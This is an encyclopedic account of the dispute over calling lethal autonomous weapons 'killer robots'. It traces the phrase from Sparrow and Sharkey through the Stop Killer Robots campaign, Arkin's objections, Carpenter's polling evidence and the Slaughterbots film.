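# The dispute over the phrase "killer robots" for autonomous weapons

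## How autonomous weapons came to be called "killer robots", 2007 to 2013

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition covers very different machines. Many warships carry a radar-guided gun to defend against incoming missiles, and navies have relied on such guns for decades. Sailors would react too slowly, so once the crew switches the gun on, it can track and fire on anything that approaches with a missile's speed and course. A machine that moved through a town, searching for people its software classed as enemy fighters and attacking them, would also meet the definition. But it would have to tell fighters from civilians, a problem the gun at sea seldom faces. People who hear "killer robot" probably picture the machine in the town, and much of the dispute over the phrase stems from that.

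Since 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has used the phrase "killer robots" in its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham's *Passing the Baton* dates the coalition's beginning to October 2012, when Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They agreed to set up a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", which Wareham coordinated until March 2021. It is now called Stop Killer Robots and has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to its *About Us* page. Critics of the name, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin and some military officials, have objected that it frightens people, trivialises the subject or describes the wrong machine.

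Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, in the talks that states have held in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. According to *The story so far*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own timeline, 87 countries attended the first meeting. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument.

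### The phrase before the campaign

The phrase "killer robots" was in use long before the campaigners of 2012 used it. *Newsweek* ran an article headlined "Birth of the Killer Robots" in June 1984. In the modern argument about autonomous weapons, the phrase appears from about 2007, in the work of a philosopher and in headlines about a roboticist.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots*, a paper for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a human soldier. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither the programmers, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine itself could be held responsible. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concluded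 that using such weapons would be unethical.

The title is blunter than the paper, which mostly uses the term "autonomous weapon systems". Sparrow sets aside "fire and forget" weapons, which steer themselves or pursue a target to a limited extent, because they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The argument concerns later machines that would make their own decisions about what to attack. Sparrow concedes early on that the idea of killer robots might seem "something out of science fiction", then spends several pages on military programmes to show that it is not. One of them was a small turbine-powered munition meant to search an area of 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and to choose for itself which of three warhead configurations to use.

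Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, reached a far larger public. He was well known in Britain as a judge on the television programme *Robot Wars*. In August 2007 he published a warning in *The Guardian*, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007). Sharkey wrote that robots that decided for themselves whom to kill were high on the American military agenda, and that governments were about to hand such decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". The article, whose title used the word "robots" but not "killer", called for international legislation.

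In February 2008 Sharkey gave a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, on the danger of a robot arms race and of robots replacing suicide bombers. The announcement was titled *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008). The same day, *AI prof* (2008), an article on the technology news site The Register, mocked the speech as Sharkey's latest "robopocalypse warning", wrote of "killbots" and "deathdroids", and advised readers to flee for their lives. A cautious organisation that took up the subject risked similar ridicule.

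The phrase was also used loosely from the start. In June 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* published a piece by Sharkey titled "March of the killer robots". The Moral Machines blog post *Sharkey on Killer Robots in the Daily Telegraph* (2009) reproduces a passage that is mostly about the American defence budget: $2.13 billion for unmanned technology in the air force, including 24 Reapers, and 36 more Predators for the army. Crews fly both drones by remote control, so they are not autonomous weapons under the definition above, though Sharkey saw them as steps towards such weapons.

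Sharkey knew what the phrase "killer robots" made people picture and kept trying to correct it. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), an interview from that August, Schley introduced the professor as "clearly keen to catch people's attention". Sharkey explained there that the danger lay in people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not in "Terminator-style" robots taking over the world. Sharkey said no software could tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it was the military whose view of artificial intelligence was "based on science fiction". Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010), a newspaper column from the following January, put the denial in its headline. Sparrow, Sharkey and the columnist all used the phrase, or came near it, and then had to spend some of their space insisting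 that they were serious.

### Why disarmament organisations kept away

Sharkey and others hoped that the NGOs with the most experience of banning weapons would take up robots next. This network had helped to bring about the treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Between 2007 and 2010, most of its members declined because they did not want the burden.

The best evidence on the reasons comes from the political scientist Charli Carpenter. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016) examines how science fiction affects real policy, an effect that scholars of international relations had often asserted but seldom observed. Carpenter interviewed leading people in the advocacy organisations in depth, and attended the campaign's main events as a participant observer, recording what went on. Disarmament professionals told Carpenter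 that the subject sounded too much like science fiction, a difficulty insiders called the "giggle factor".

Being laughed at would matter to an NGO that lobbies on weapons, because it has no votes and little money and depends on officials believing that it knows what it is talking about. An adviser who has lost a diplomat's respect over robots may not get it back for a meeting on cluster bombs. Still, interviews establish only the reasons that people give. Autonomous weapons of the feared kind had no victims yet, while campaigners against landmines could bring maimed survivors to a conference. An organisation could have put the subject off for that reason alone, whatever the weapons were called, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

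The timeline of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists a British group, Landmine Action, as supporting a treaty in 2008 against machines that make their own targeting decisions. In 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded an academic body, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. It called at its founding for a ban on "armed autonomous unmanned systems", a sober phrase that was unlikely to hold many readers' attention. In 2011 Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". By then a Dutch peace organisation, IKV Pax Christi, had also published its concerns. There was still no settled term when larger organisations became involved.

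### Two wordings in 2012

Two of those organisations made opposite choices within a year. Article 36, a small British NGO, is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. In 2012 it called for a ban on military systems able to select and attack targets autonomously. This lawyerly wording defines the weapons by those two functions and doesn't describe their appearance. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* describes the group as the first NGO to call for a ban, a claim somewhat at odds with Landmine Action's 2008 position. Few people outside the field noticed Article 36's call or Landmine Action's position.

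On 19 November 2012, a month after the meeting that founded the campaign, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a 50-page report titled *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) summarised the report's legal argument that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain killing in war, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm they did would weaken the law's power to deter. It introduced the weapons by their formal name and added that people "sometimes" called them killer robots. Sparrow's paper also used the arresting phrase in its title and the technical one in its argument.

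In the release, Human Rights Watch also used the phrase "future weapons". This excluded ships' missile defence guns from its case, because they already select and fire on targets. The description "choose and fire on targets without human intervention" would otherwise have covered them.

The press covered the report immediately. An Agence France-Presse story, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), opened with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission from their human handlers", but the photograph with it showed an experimental pilotless US Navy aircraft.

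This was a mixed result for anyone who remembered the giggle factor. A large news agency had reported the warning seriously on the day it came out, but had mentioned Hollywood in the first sentence. It is hard to tell how much of the coverage was due to the title. Human Rights Watch is a far larger organisation than Article 36, and its report came out in the same month as the US Department of Defense's first policy directive on autonomy in weapons, so the subject might have made the news under a duller name.

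Sharkey soon argued against the comparison with films. His column in *The Guardian* on 3 December had "killer robots" in its headline, but it said that the robots in the report were not "Terminator-style cyborgs" and that there was not "even a whiff of Skynet", the computer network that sends murderous humanoid machines after people in the Terminator films. Robots and Avatars reposted the column as *'America's mindless killer robots must be stopped' by Noel Sharkey* (2012).

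### The launch in London

Wareham recalls that media pundits "instantly derided" the campaign's name, but that some officials, including serving military officers, asked where the campaign had been and had expected or even hoped for one. Wareham wrote this on leaving the coordinator's post, and had a strong incentive to remember the doubters as wrong. If the account is right, though, the organisations that stayed away before 2010 had misjudged officials, whose ridicule they feared most.

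By the spring of 2013 the campaigners were trying to manage the association with science fiction rather than avoid it. The launch began on 22 April, when about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs met to plan their work, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*. The next day they held a news conference and then took a robot to Parliament Square. Article 36, which had used a dry legal formula the year before, organised the event and had promised photographers a human-sized talking robot in its *Media Advisory* (2013).

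The campaigners had a robot of their own called David Wreckham, a pun on the footballer David Beckham. It handed out bumper stickers and had a Twitter account. Mines Action Canada, a member organisation of the campaign, introduced it as "a friendly robot campaigning for a ban on killer robots". The joke made clear that the campaigners objected only to robots that kill. Making the joke themselves was also one way to deal with the giggle factor.

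Press coverage may not have made clear that the robot, David Wreckham, was a friendly one there to oppose killer robots. Fortune (2013), in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, wrote that the scene outside Parliament, with its life-size machine, ponytailed professor and Nobel laureate, had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". A Space Daily news report described activists wheeling out "a home-made robot" but did not mention that it was friendly. Agence France-Presse captioned its photograph of the scene as a mock "killer robot".

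The campaigners had picked the words "killer robots" for their power to attract attention, but they had argued among themselves about this sort of risk. Carpenter describes a dispute over red eyes in the campaign's logo. In the Terminator films, the machine has glowing red eyes under its human skin, so the choice of colour affected how closely the logo would resemble a Hollywood killer robot.

Their written material was more careful than the stunt. The launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), put the formal term first and gave "killer robots" as another name for it. British organisations, including the Methodist Church and a Quaker body, also wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* describes the letter as a request that the government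 clarify its position on "autonomous weapons". In speech, campaigners mixed formal and informal language. Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted its arms director, Steve Goose, as saying that killer robots "would cross moral and legal boundaries".

The name got a mixed reception among people who built robots, even those who liked the cause. Four days after the launch, Matthew Ebisu and AJung Moon published *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) on Robohub, a website for roboticists. They opened with just the words "killer robots", which they said were enough to "conjure up images of chaos and destruction". They added that many artificial intelligence researchers had grown tired of hearing about the idea from friends and colleagues. Ebisu and Moon nevertheless called the launch timely and told readers how to support the campaign.

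Governments moved quickly by the standards of arms control, but they did not use the phrase "killer robots". In May 2013 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the 117 states parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May on what they called "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The campaigners learned to use the diplomats' terms as well as their own. Addressing the delegates in Geneva four years later, Wareham (2017) gave the coalition's full name, including "killer robots", then said "fully autonomous weapons" and added the diplomats' term for them.

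## The charge of scaremongering and the campaign's answer, 2013 to 2015

Objections to the phrase "killer robots" began five months before the campaign's launch in London. About a week after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, called the phrase "an intentionally deceptive term" meant to scare people who don't know how robots work. In *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, he argued that "killer" suggests a sinister motive, whereas a robot only has a program. If someone programmed a robot to attack people at random, he argued, the programmer would be the danger. His warning about machines is fair, but it is weak evidence that the phrase is deceptive, because English speakers talk about killer storms without supposing that storms have motives.

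The campaigners' appeals to the public drew a broader attack. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed supporters a petition asking President Obama to stop the development of killer robots. *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduced the email on Lawfare, a national security law website that Benjamin Wittes edits. The email described a robot that might not realise that a child running into the street with a toy gun was harmless, or understand a mother pleading for her child's life. Wittes thought the rhetoric "quite extreme". Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had been debating autonomous weapons with Lawfare's writers in long, careful posts, and Wittes asked whether the email was the serious conversation Malinowski had wanted.

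Malinowski replied that large organisations must sometimes "simplify and amplify their messages" to build support. He conceded that the email was "clearly over-simplified" and that nobody was close to deploying such robots among mothers and children. But he wrote that campaigners sometimes had to establish a red line before a more thoughtful discussion of how to hold it.

Gregory McNeal, a law professor, rejected this defence in *Forbes* a few days later. *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) quoted his article at length. McNeal charged that Human Rights Watch's approach was "premised on using scare tactics" and that it did not confine the phrase to fundraising. Its own experts used the phrase in a video called "Pull the Plug on Killer Robots". Steve Goose, its arms director, had used it in an article to make legal claims, for example that killer robots could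 not adequately distinguish combatants from civilians.

McNeal's examples show that the phrase appeared throughout the organisation's expert work, but not that it was what frightened people. Goose's claim about civilians would be no stronger or weaker if it said "fully autonomous weapons" instead. The email is better evidence of an appeal to fear, but most of its force comes from the child and the mother, and it would still be alarming without the phrase.

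### Arkin's case against a ban driven by fear

The most serious objection to frightening the public came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who argued that frightened people might ban weapons that could save civilians.

Arkin's argument starts from the conduct of soldiers. His 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists reasons war crimes persist: troops seek revenge after heavy losses, they are young or badly trained, their orders are unclear, they are frustrated, or they enjoy the power to kill. He thought modern combat put people under such strain that many could not be expected to strictly follow the laws of war.

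Arkin argued that a robot would not need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could hold its fire, since its commander would lose only a machine. Engineers could also build it without the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgment, and give it sensors better than human eyes and ears. Arkin added that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He cited the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this is believed to have happened. Robots working alongside soldiers might also deter crimes by recording and reporting them.

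Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. In his view, even imperfect robots would save some civilian lives if they made fewer unlawful attacks than the soldiers they replaced, and there might then be a moral duty to use them. He noted that Human Rights Watch had described the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative. He thought it contradictory for the organisation to demand a ban on autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians too.

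Arkin thought the goal of reducing civilian casualties attainable "but not soon and not easily", and described his laboratory's work, a prototype tested in simulation, as "baby-steps". In *Counterpoint*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) proposed using the robots only on narrow missions, such as clearing a room, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. They would fight alongside soldiers in wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, where they would encounter more civilians. In the meantime he supported a moratorium, and he said he would not oppose a ban if the goal proved out of reach. Neither Arkin nor the campaign wanted anyone to deploy these weapons yet, but they disagreed about whether to ban them permanently.

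Arkin attacked fear as a basis for that decision. In the 2013 essay he urged readers not to accept "the fears that Hollywood and science fiction in general foist upon us". In 2015 he asked them to "remove pathos and hype" and attend to the technical, legal and ethical questions. He did not object to the words "killer robots" in either essay, although people often count him among the critics of the name. His 2015 article cites four pieces with the phrase in their titles, including "Bring on the killer robots" from *Newsweek* and "In defense of killer robots" from *The Wall Street Journal*, both of which he quoted approvingly. Their writers evidently thought they could use the name and still argue against a ban.

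Whether fear of the weapons is a mistake depends largely on whether Arkin is right that robots could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If he is, a name that turned people against the weapons could lead to more civilian deaths, but the alarm it caused would be useful if robots would kill more civilians than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, who believed they would kill more, debated Arkin in front of diplomats in May 2014.

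### The Terminator in Geneva

At the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the CCW, Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), the campaign's account of the meeting. Sharkey repeated his view that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and added that only an experienced commander could judge how much harm to civilians a military advantage would justify. Jody Williams, the campaigner against landmines, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties.

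The next day Nils Melzer, a lawyer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warned delegates not to "get carried away with the nightmare picture" of the Terminator. He then argued that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal and might avoid abuses that people commit out of emotion. Charli Carpenter described the presentation in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for general readers on the political science website Good Authority. She wrote that Melzer opened with a slide from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. She took this as "a veiled jab at NGOs".

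Carpenter pointed out that no campaigner had mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop in the meeting hall. She wrote that the speakers who referred to science fiction were supporters of the weapons who wanted to dismiss the campaigners' case as hype. That isn't quite right, because Wareham reported that Brazil's ambassador, who chaired the session on ethics, called the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction "fundamental".

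But Melzer had not invented the association. *The Wall Street Journal* headlined its story on the meeting "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", a reference to the subtitle of *Terminator 2*, and illustrated it with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*, so readers of both reports saw film robots, whatever the campaigners said at the meeting.

### How the campaigners defended the name

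In August 2014 Wareham told *The Atlantic* that Human Rights Watch had put "killer robots" in the title of *Losing Humanity* "to be provocative and get attention" (the article also appeared in Nextgov as *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?*, 2014). She called the choice "shameless campaigning and advocacy", but said the phrase was a good way to start a discussion of real problems. She also said that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot".

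Some of the campaign's allies had reservations about the phrase. Ryan Gariepy was the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, which supplied the Canadian and American armed forces and had just declared its support for the campaign. He told the magazine that the phrase was "a little bit sensationalist" and not very specific, but that he would use it if society needed it to address the issue. Its meaning varied even within the article. Clearpath meant robots that could decide to use lethal force without human intervention, while Human Rights Watch included robots that could choose to use force of any kind against people. Wareham said there had been "a push away" from settling on one definition.

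Nextgov also compared the phrase with the names that armed forces choose. The United States named a nuclear missile "Peacekeeper" and its invasion of Iraq "Operation Iraqi Freedom". The researcher Charles Kauffman has argued that weapons get gentler names as they become more powerful. If so, the campaigners were not alone in choosing words to influence people, and the complaint about loaded language looks selective, though "killer robots" is no more exact as a result.

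Marc Garlasco, a veteran of campaigns against other weapons, defended the phrase as a response to ridicule. He compared it to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He told Carpenter that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if campaigners never mentioned it, and that they did better to bring it up, drop it and turn to the real world.

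Newspapers had been writing about killer robots for years, and disarmament organisations had stayed away from the subject partly because they feared ridicule. By 2013 a duller name would not have stopped people associating the campaign with killer robots, though the campaigners could still have chosen one that didn't encourage them to.

Carpenter, who clearly sympathised with the campaigners, made the fullest case for the campaign in *The SkyNet factor*, which rejects four "myths" about it. The first myth was that campaigners were reacting to films. Carpenter replied that the scientists who raised the alarm were worried about real military programmes and whether the machines could obey the laws of war. The second was that the issue got media attention because of the name. She answered that reporters had used Terminator references since 2007, long before the NGOs became involved.

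The second reply proves less than Carpenter suggests. Earlier coverage shows that the subject could reach the newspapers without the campaign's name, but the name may still have brought more coverage. Wareham said the campaign chose it to attract attention.

The third myth was that campaigners built their case on science fiction. Carpenter wrote that they used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and of "meaningful human control", their standard for human involvement in each use of force. After much deliberation they had chosen a logo of gears and crosshairs and a friendly mascot, to separate the subject from Hollywood. Wareham told Carpenter that they had said in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator, and she blamed the press for the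 "silly headlines". Carpenter added that editors usually choose the headlines and pictures, and that several authors had told her they were dismayed by the results.

The campaigners used science fiction more freely than Carpenter allows. In January 2013 Wittes (2013) published a serious post by Malinowski about regulation in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*. Malinowski ended it with a clip from a Hindi version of *Terminator 2* and joked that his opponents would be either the villains or the naive characters in a future film about their times. He wrote that films should not be the main frame of reference, but he defended science fiction as a way of imagining moral dilemmas and warned of "terminator drones" policing dictatorships. That October, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Goose's warning that killer robots might go "from a science fiction nightmare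 to a deadly reality". *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites two pieces Wareham wrote in early 2014, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

All of this is consistent with Garlasco's advice to mention science fiction and move on. But the campaigners had denied only that they were afraid of the Terminator, and they continued to use science fiction to introduce the subject.

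Wareham admitted that the campaigners wanted to provoke people, as most campaigners do. McNeal's charge of scare tactics also requires that the name made people more afraid than the facts warranted. Wareham did not concede that, and Carpenter thought she could show it was false.

The remark about governments is more damaging. If no government wants to look "pro-killer-robot", then a government that opposes a ban for Arkin's reasons is at a disadvantage before anyone has heard them. The name would then work by embarrassing opponents, even if it frightened nobody. Wareham reported some sign of such reluctance at the Geneva meeting, where no country vigorously defended the weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their desirability. But governments also have other reasons to be quiet about weapons they don't yet have. Even if they were embarrassed, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt,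 the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban.

### Did the words change people's answers?

Carpenter's fourth myth was that Terminator references were needlessly scaring the public, and here she had an experiment. Its result mattered partly for legal reasons. Under the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war since 1899, "the dictates of the public conscience" protect people where no specific rule does. Carpenter argued that public opinion was therefore relevant to the law on new weapons. If the opposition came from a scary label, it would be poor evidence of anyone's conscience. (In Geneva the American delegation dismissed the whole idea, saying that the law could not change whenever public opinion did.)

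The polling company YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 American adults online between 10 and 12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the campaign's launch. The first question, as given in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), told some respondents that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". It then asked how they felt about the trend towards using "completely autonomous robotic weapons" in war. Others saw "lethal robots" in place of "robotic weapons".

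The words "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, as part of the campaign's name. Some respondents read that citizen groups had launched "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and others read that the groups had launched "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". All respondents then read that the groups wanted a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life.

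| Answer, all wordings combined | Autonomous weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Fifty-five per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, and 53 per cent supported the campaign. In a University of Massachusetts press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), Carpenter reported no significant difference between the wordings. She said the idea of taking humans out of the loop frightened people, who were "not simply scared of the label".

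The survey's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample. If half the respondents saw each wording, the margin was about 5 points for each half and about 7 for the difference between them. A survey of this size would probably have missed an effect of 5 points, such as the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" raising support from 50 to 55 per cent. Carpenter would almost certainly have seen an effect of 15 points, so the result counts against the idea that the label was responsible for most of the opposition.

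The survey's design also made it hard for the label to affect the answers. Everyone read about weapons that fire without a human in the loop, which may have been alarming enough that the label made little difference. The terms "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" are also similar. Respondents given the dry wording of the second question might already have read about "killer robots" in the news. Carpenter measured opposition to the weapons and support for the campaign, not fear, so the totals could stay the same even if the name frightened some people and seemed silly to others.

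Some of the other results fit poorly with the view that ignorance lay behind the opposition. According to the university's release, people with more education and those who followed the news most closely were more opposed. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent disapproved, though a national sample of 1,000 can have included only a few of them. Regular news readers would also have seen more headlines about killer robots, so the press may have influenced their answers.

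Carpenter's survey also tested whether films affected attitudes to the weapons. YouGov asked respondents which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included some featuring killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. Kevin Young and Carpenter analysed the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised the paper for Good Authority. They again found no effect from calling the weapons killer robots, even after adjusting for other influences on people's attitudes. Across the whole sample, being asked about the films first made no significant difference.

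Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. They concluded that the films affected a small subculture of fans, and that most Americans' opposition came from legitimate fears about the weapons. Their evidence for the second point includes respondents' own explanations, few of which mentioned science fiction.

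The finding about fans may be due to chance, because the heaviest viewers made up a small part of a single sample. Even if watching science fiction is linked to opposing the weapons, the films might not have caused the opposition, since people already uneasy about machines may enjoy films about them. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), Carpenter noted that Hollywood offered many kinds of armed robot, including sympathetic ones. She suspected that stories of robot uprisings had become prominent because people were already worried about autonomous killing.

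The 2018 paper used the same survey, so it is not an independent test. All the respondents were Americans who answered during one week in 2013, so their answers can't establish how the phrase affects people in other countries or what effect years of repetition might have. They are also a poor guide to the reactions of diplomats and officers, to whom disarmament organisations had once feared looking foolish.

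*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more prone to error than systems under human control. If so, good evidence for Arkin's claim that robots could make fewer mistakes than soldiers might win over some of the public, whatever campaigners called the weapons.

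## The charge that the phrase describes the wrong machine, 2014 to 2018

The phrase "killer robots" could mislead people about which weapons the campaigners wanted to ban, even if it scared nobody. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former army ranger who had helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, made this point in a November 2014 Politico article headlined "Do Killer Robots Save Lives?" The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where both were fellows, published the article's opening as *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Horowitz and Scharre called the phrase striking and asked whether it covered homing munitions such as torpedoes, which have had some autonomy since the Second World War and are used by nearly every modern military.

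Scharre and Horowitz accused some activists of blurring the line between killer robots and "merely 'smart weapons'", and so of pushing to ban the precision-guided munitions that, in their view, had dramatically reduced civilian casualties.

A homing torpedo is a good test of the definition because whether it counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on how it is fired. Suppose a submarine's crew detects a warship and fires at it, and the torpedo follows the sound of the ship's engines. The crew chose that ship, so the torpedo has not selected a target and is not an autonomous weapon. Suppose instead that the crew fires the same torpedo into a stretch of sea where they expect a convoy, and it homes in on whichever ship it hears first. Nobody chose that particular ship, so whether the torpedo "selected" it depends on whether choosing an area and a type of noise counts as choosing a target.

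The phrase "killer robot" doesn't help to answer that. It could describe both launches, since a torpedo guides itself and kills people, but neither involved the machine most people picture. The campaign's formal term, "fully autonomous weapons", doesn't answer the question either, but it at least sounds as if it needs a definition. People who hear "killer robot" may think they already know what a treaty would ban.

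Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, two computer scientists and a philosopher, later drew the distinction more exactly in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018). For centuries, they wrote, a soldier had aimed at a particular target before firing. With an autonomous weapon, someone would specify the target in advance by an abstract rule, and the machine would attack whatever matched it. By that test, the first torpedo is an ordinary weapon and the second is a crude autonomous one. The three thought it more useful to ask which functions armed forces hand over to software. Automatic navigation has raised few questions, but automatic identification and targeting are more sensitive.

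Mary Wareham had acknowledged that the campaigners were reluctant to settle on one definition, and they had reason to be. In treaty talks the definition determines what the treaty bans, and an early one would have let governments dispute its wording, or design weapons to avoid it, before they had agreed that there was a problem. Human Rights Watch probably did not want to ban smart bombs, since it had called their use in cities a moral imperative. But because the campaigners did not say exactly which weapons they meant, critics could choose the interpretation that made the campaign look worst.

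Experts who accept much the same definition still disagree about which weapons it covers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who supports a ban, excludes antimissile systems. Russell (2022) calls them "autonomous but not lethal" because they fire at missiles, not people. Scharre includes them, and has said that at least 30 countries have such weapons under human supervision.

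### From the Terminator to "Slaughterbots"

Scharre used the popular imagery himself. He and Horowitz recommended their Politico article to readers of the website War on the Rocks in *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?* (2014), calling the article's headline "a bit more sensational" and pointing out that authors don't choose headlines. Authors usually do choose their chapter titles, however, and in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre called the first part "Robopocalypse Now" and the second "Building the Terminator", and gave a chapter on home-made weapons the subtitle "DIY Killer Robots".

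NPR adapted his radio interview about the book as Michigan Public's *Autonomous Weapons Would Take Warfare To A New Domain, Without Humans*. In it, he said that "killer robots" might be a bit sensational, but that he was talking about a weapon that could "make its own decisions about who to kill". He objected there to the phrase's tone but seemed to think that it conveyed the basic idea well enough.

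Russell is harder on the phrase, although he is on the campaigners' side. He calls "killer robots" a common but misleading name and says that the press's pictures of the Terminator have misled people into concluding that autonomous weapons are science fiction, or into thinking that the danger is something like Skynet becoming conscious and deciding to kill everyone. In an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior US Defense Department official who said "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world.

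If the official meant what he said, the imagery had misled someone with influence over policy. But he may have wanted to end the conversation by making the campaigners' case look silly, as supporters of the weapons had done in Geneva with references to the Terminator.

Russell decided to replace the picture with *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes released in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company shows an audience a drone small enough to sit in his hand. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Swarms of the drones then kill members of Congress and university students.

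The film began as a one-page outline by Russell. A production company called Space Digital helped turn it into a script and a film, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, paid for it. People often attribute the film to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which did not make it but, as Digital Trends reported, hosted the UN event where it was shown. Russell thought the production team had also come up with the name, one of 10 or 15 they considered. He and his colleagues had been calling the weapons "drones", which upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks.

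Scharre attacked the film that December in IEEE Spectrum. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives the article's opening, in which he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes some of the assumptions he found questionable or "completely fanciful": that there are no effective defences against tiny armed drones, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He also argued that nobody could keep the underlying technology from terrorists, because anyone can buy a hobby drone and download the software. If so, a treaty could not prevent crude versions of the weapon.

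Russell had already answered some of these points when speaking to Crowder. He said terrorists with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by remote control, and would need autonomy only to launch tens of thousands. A treaty could stop companies from making that many, he said, much as the chemical weapons treaty stops mass production of weapons that are easy to make. He knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. He then wrote a point-by-point reply to Scharre with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark.

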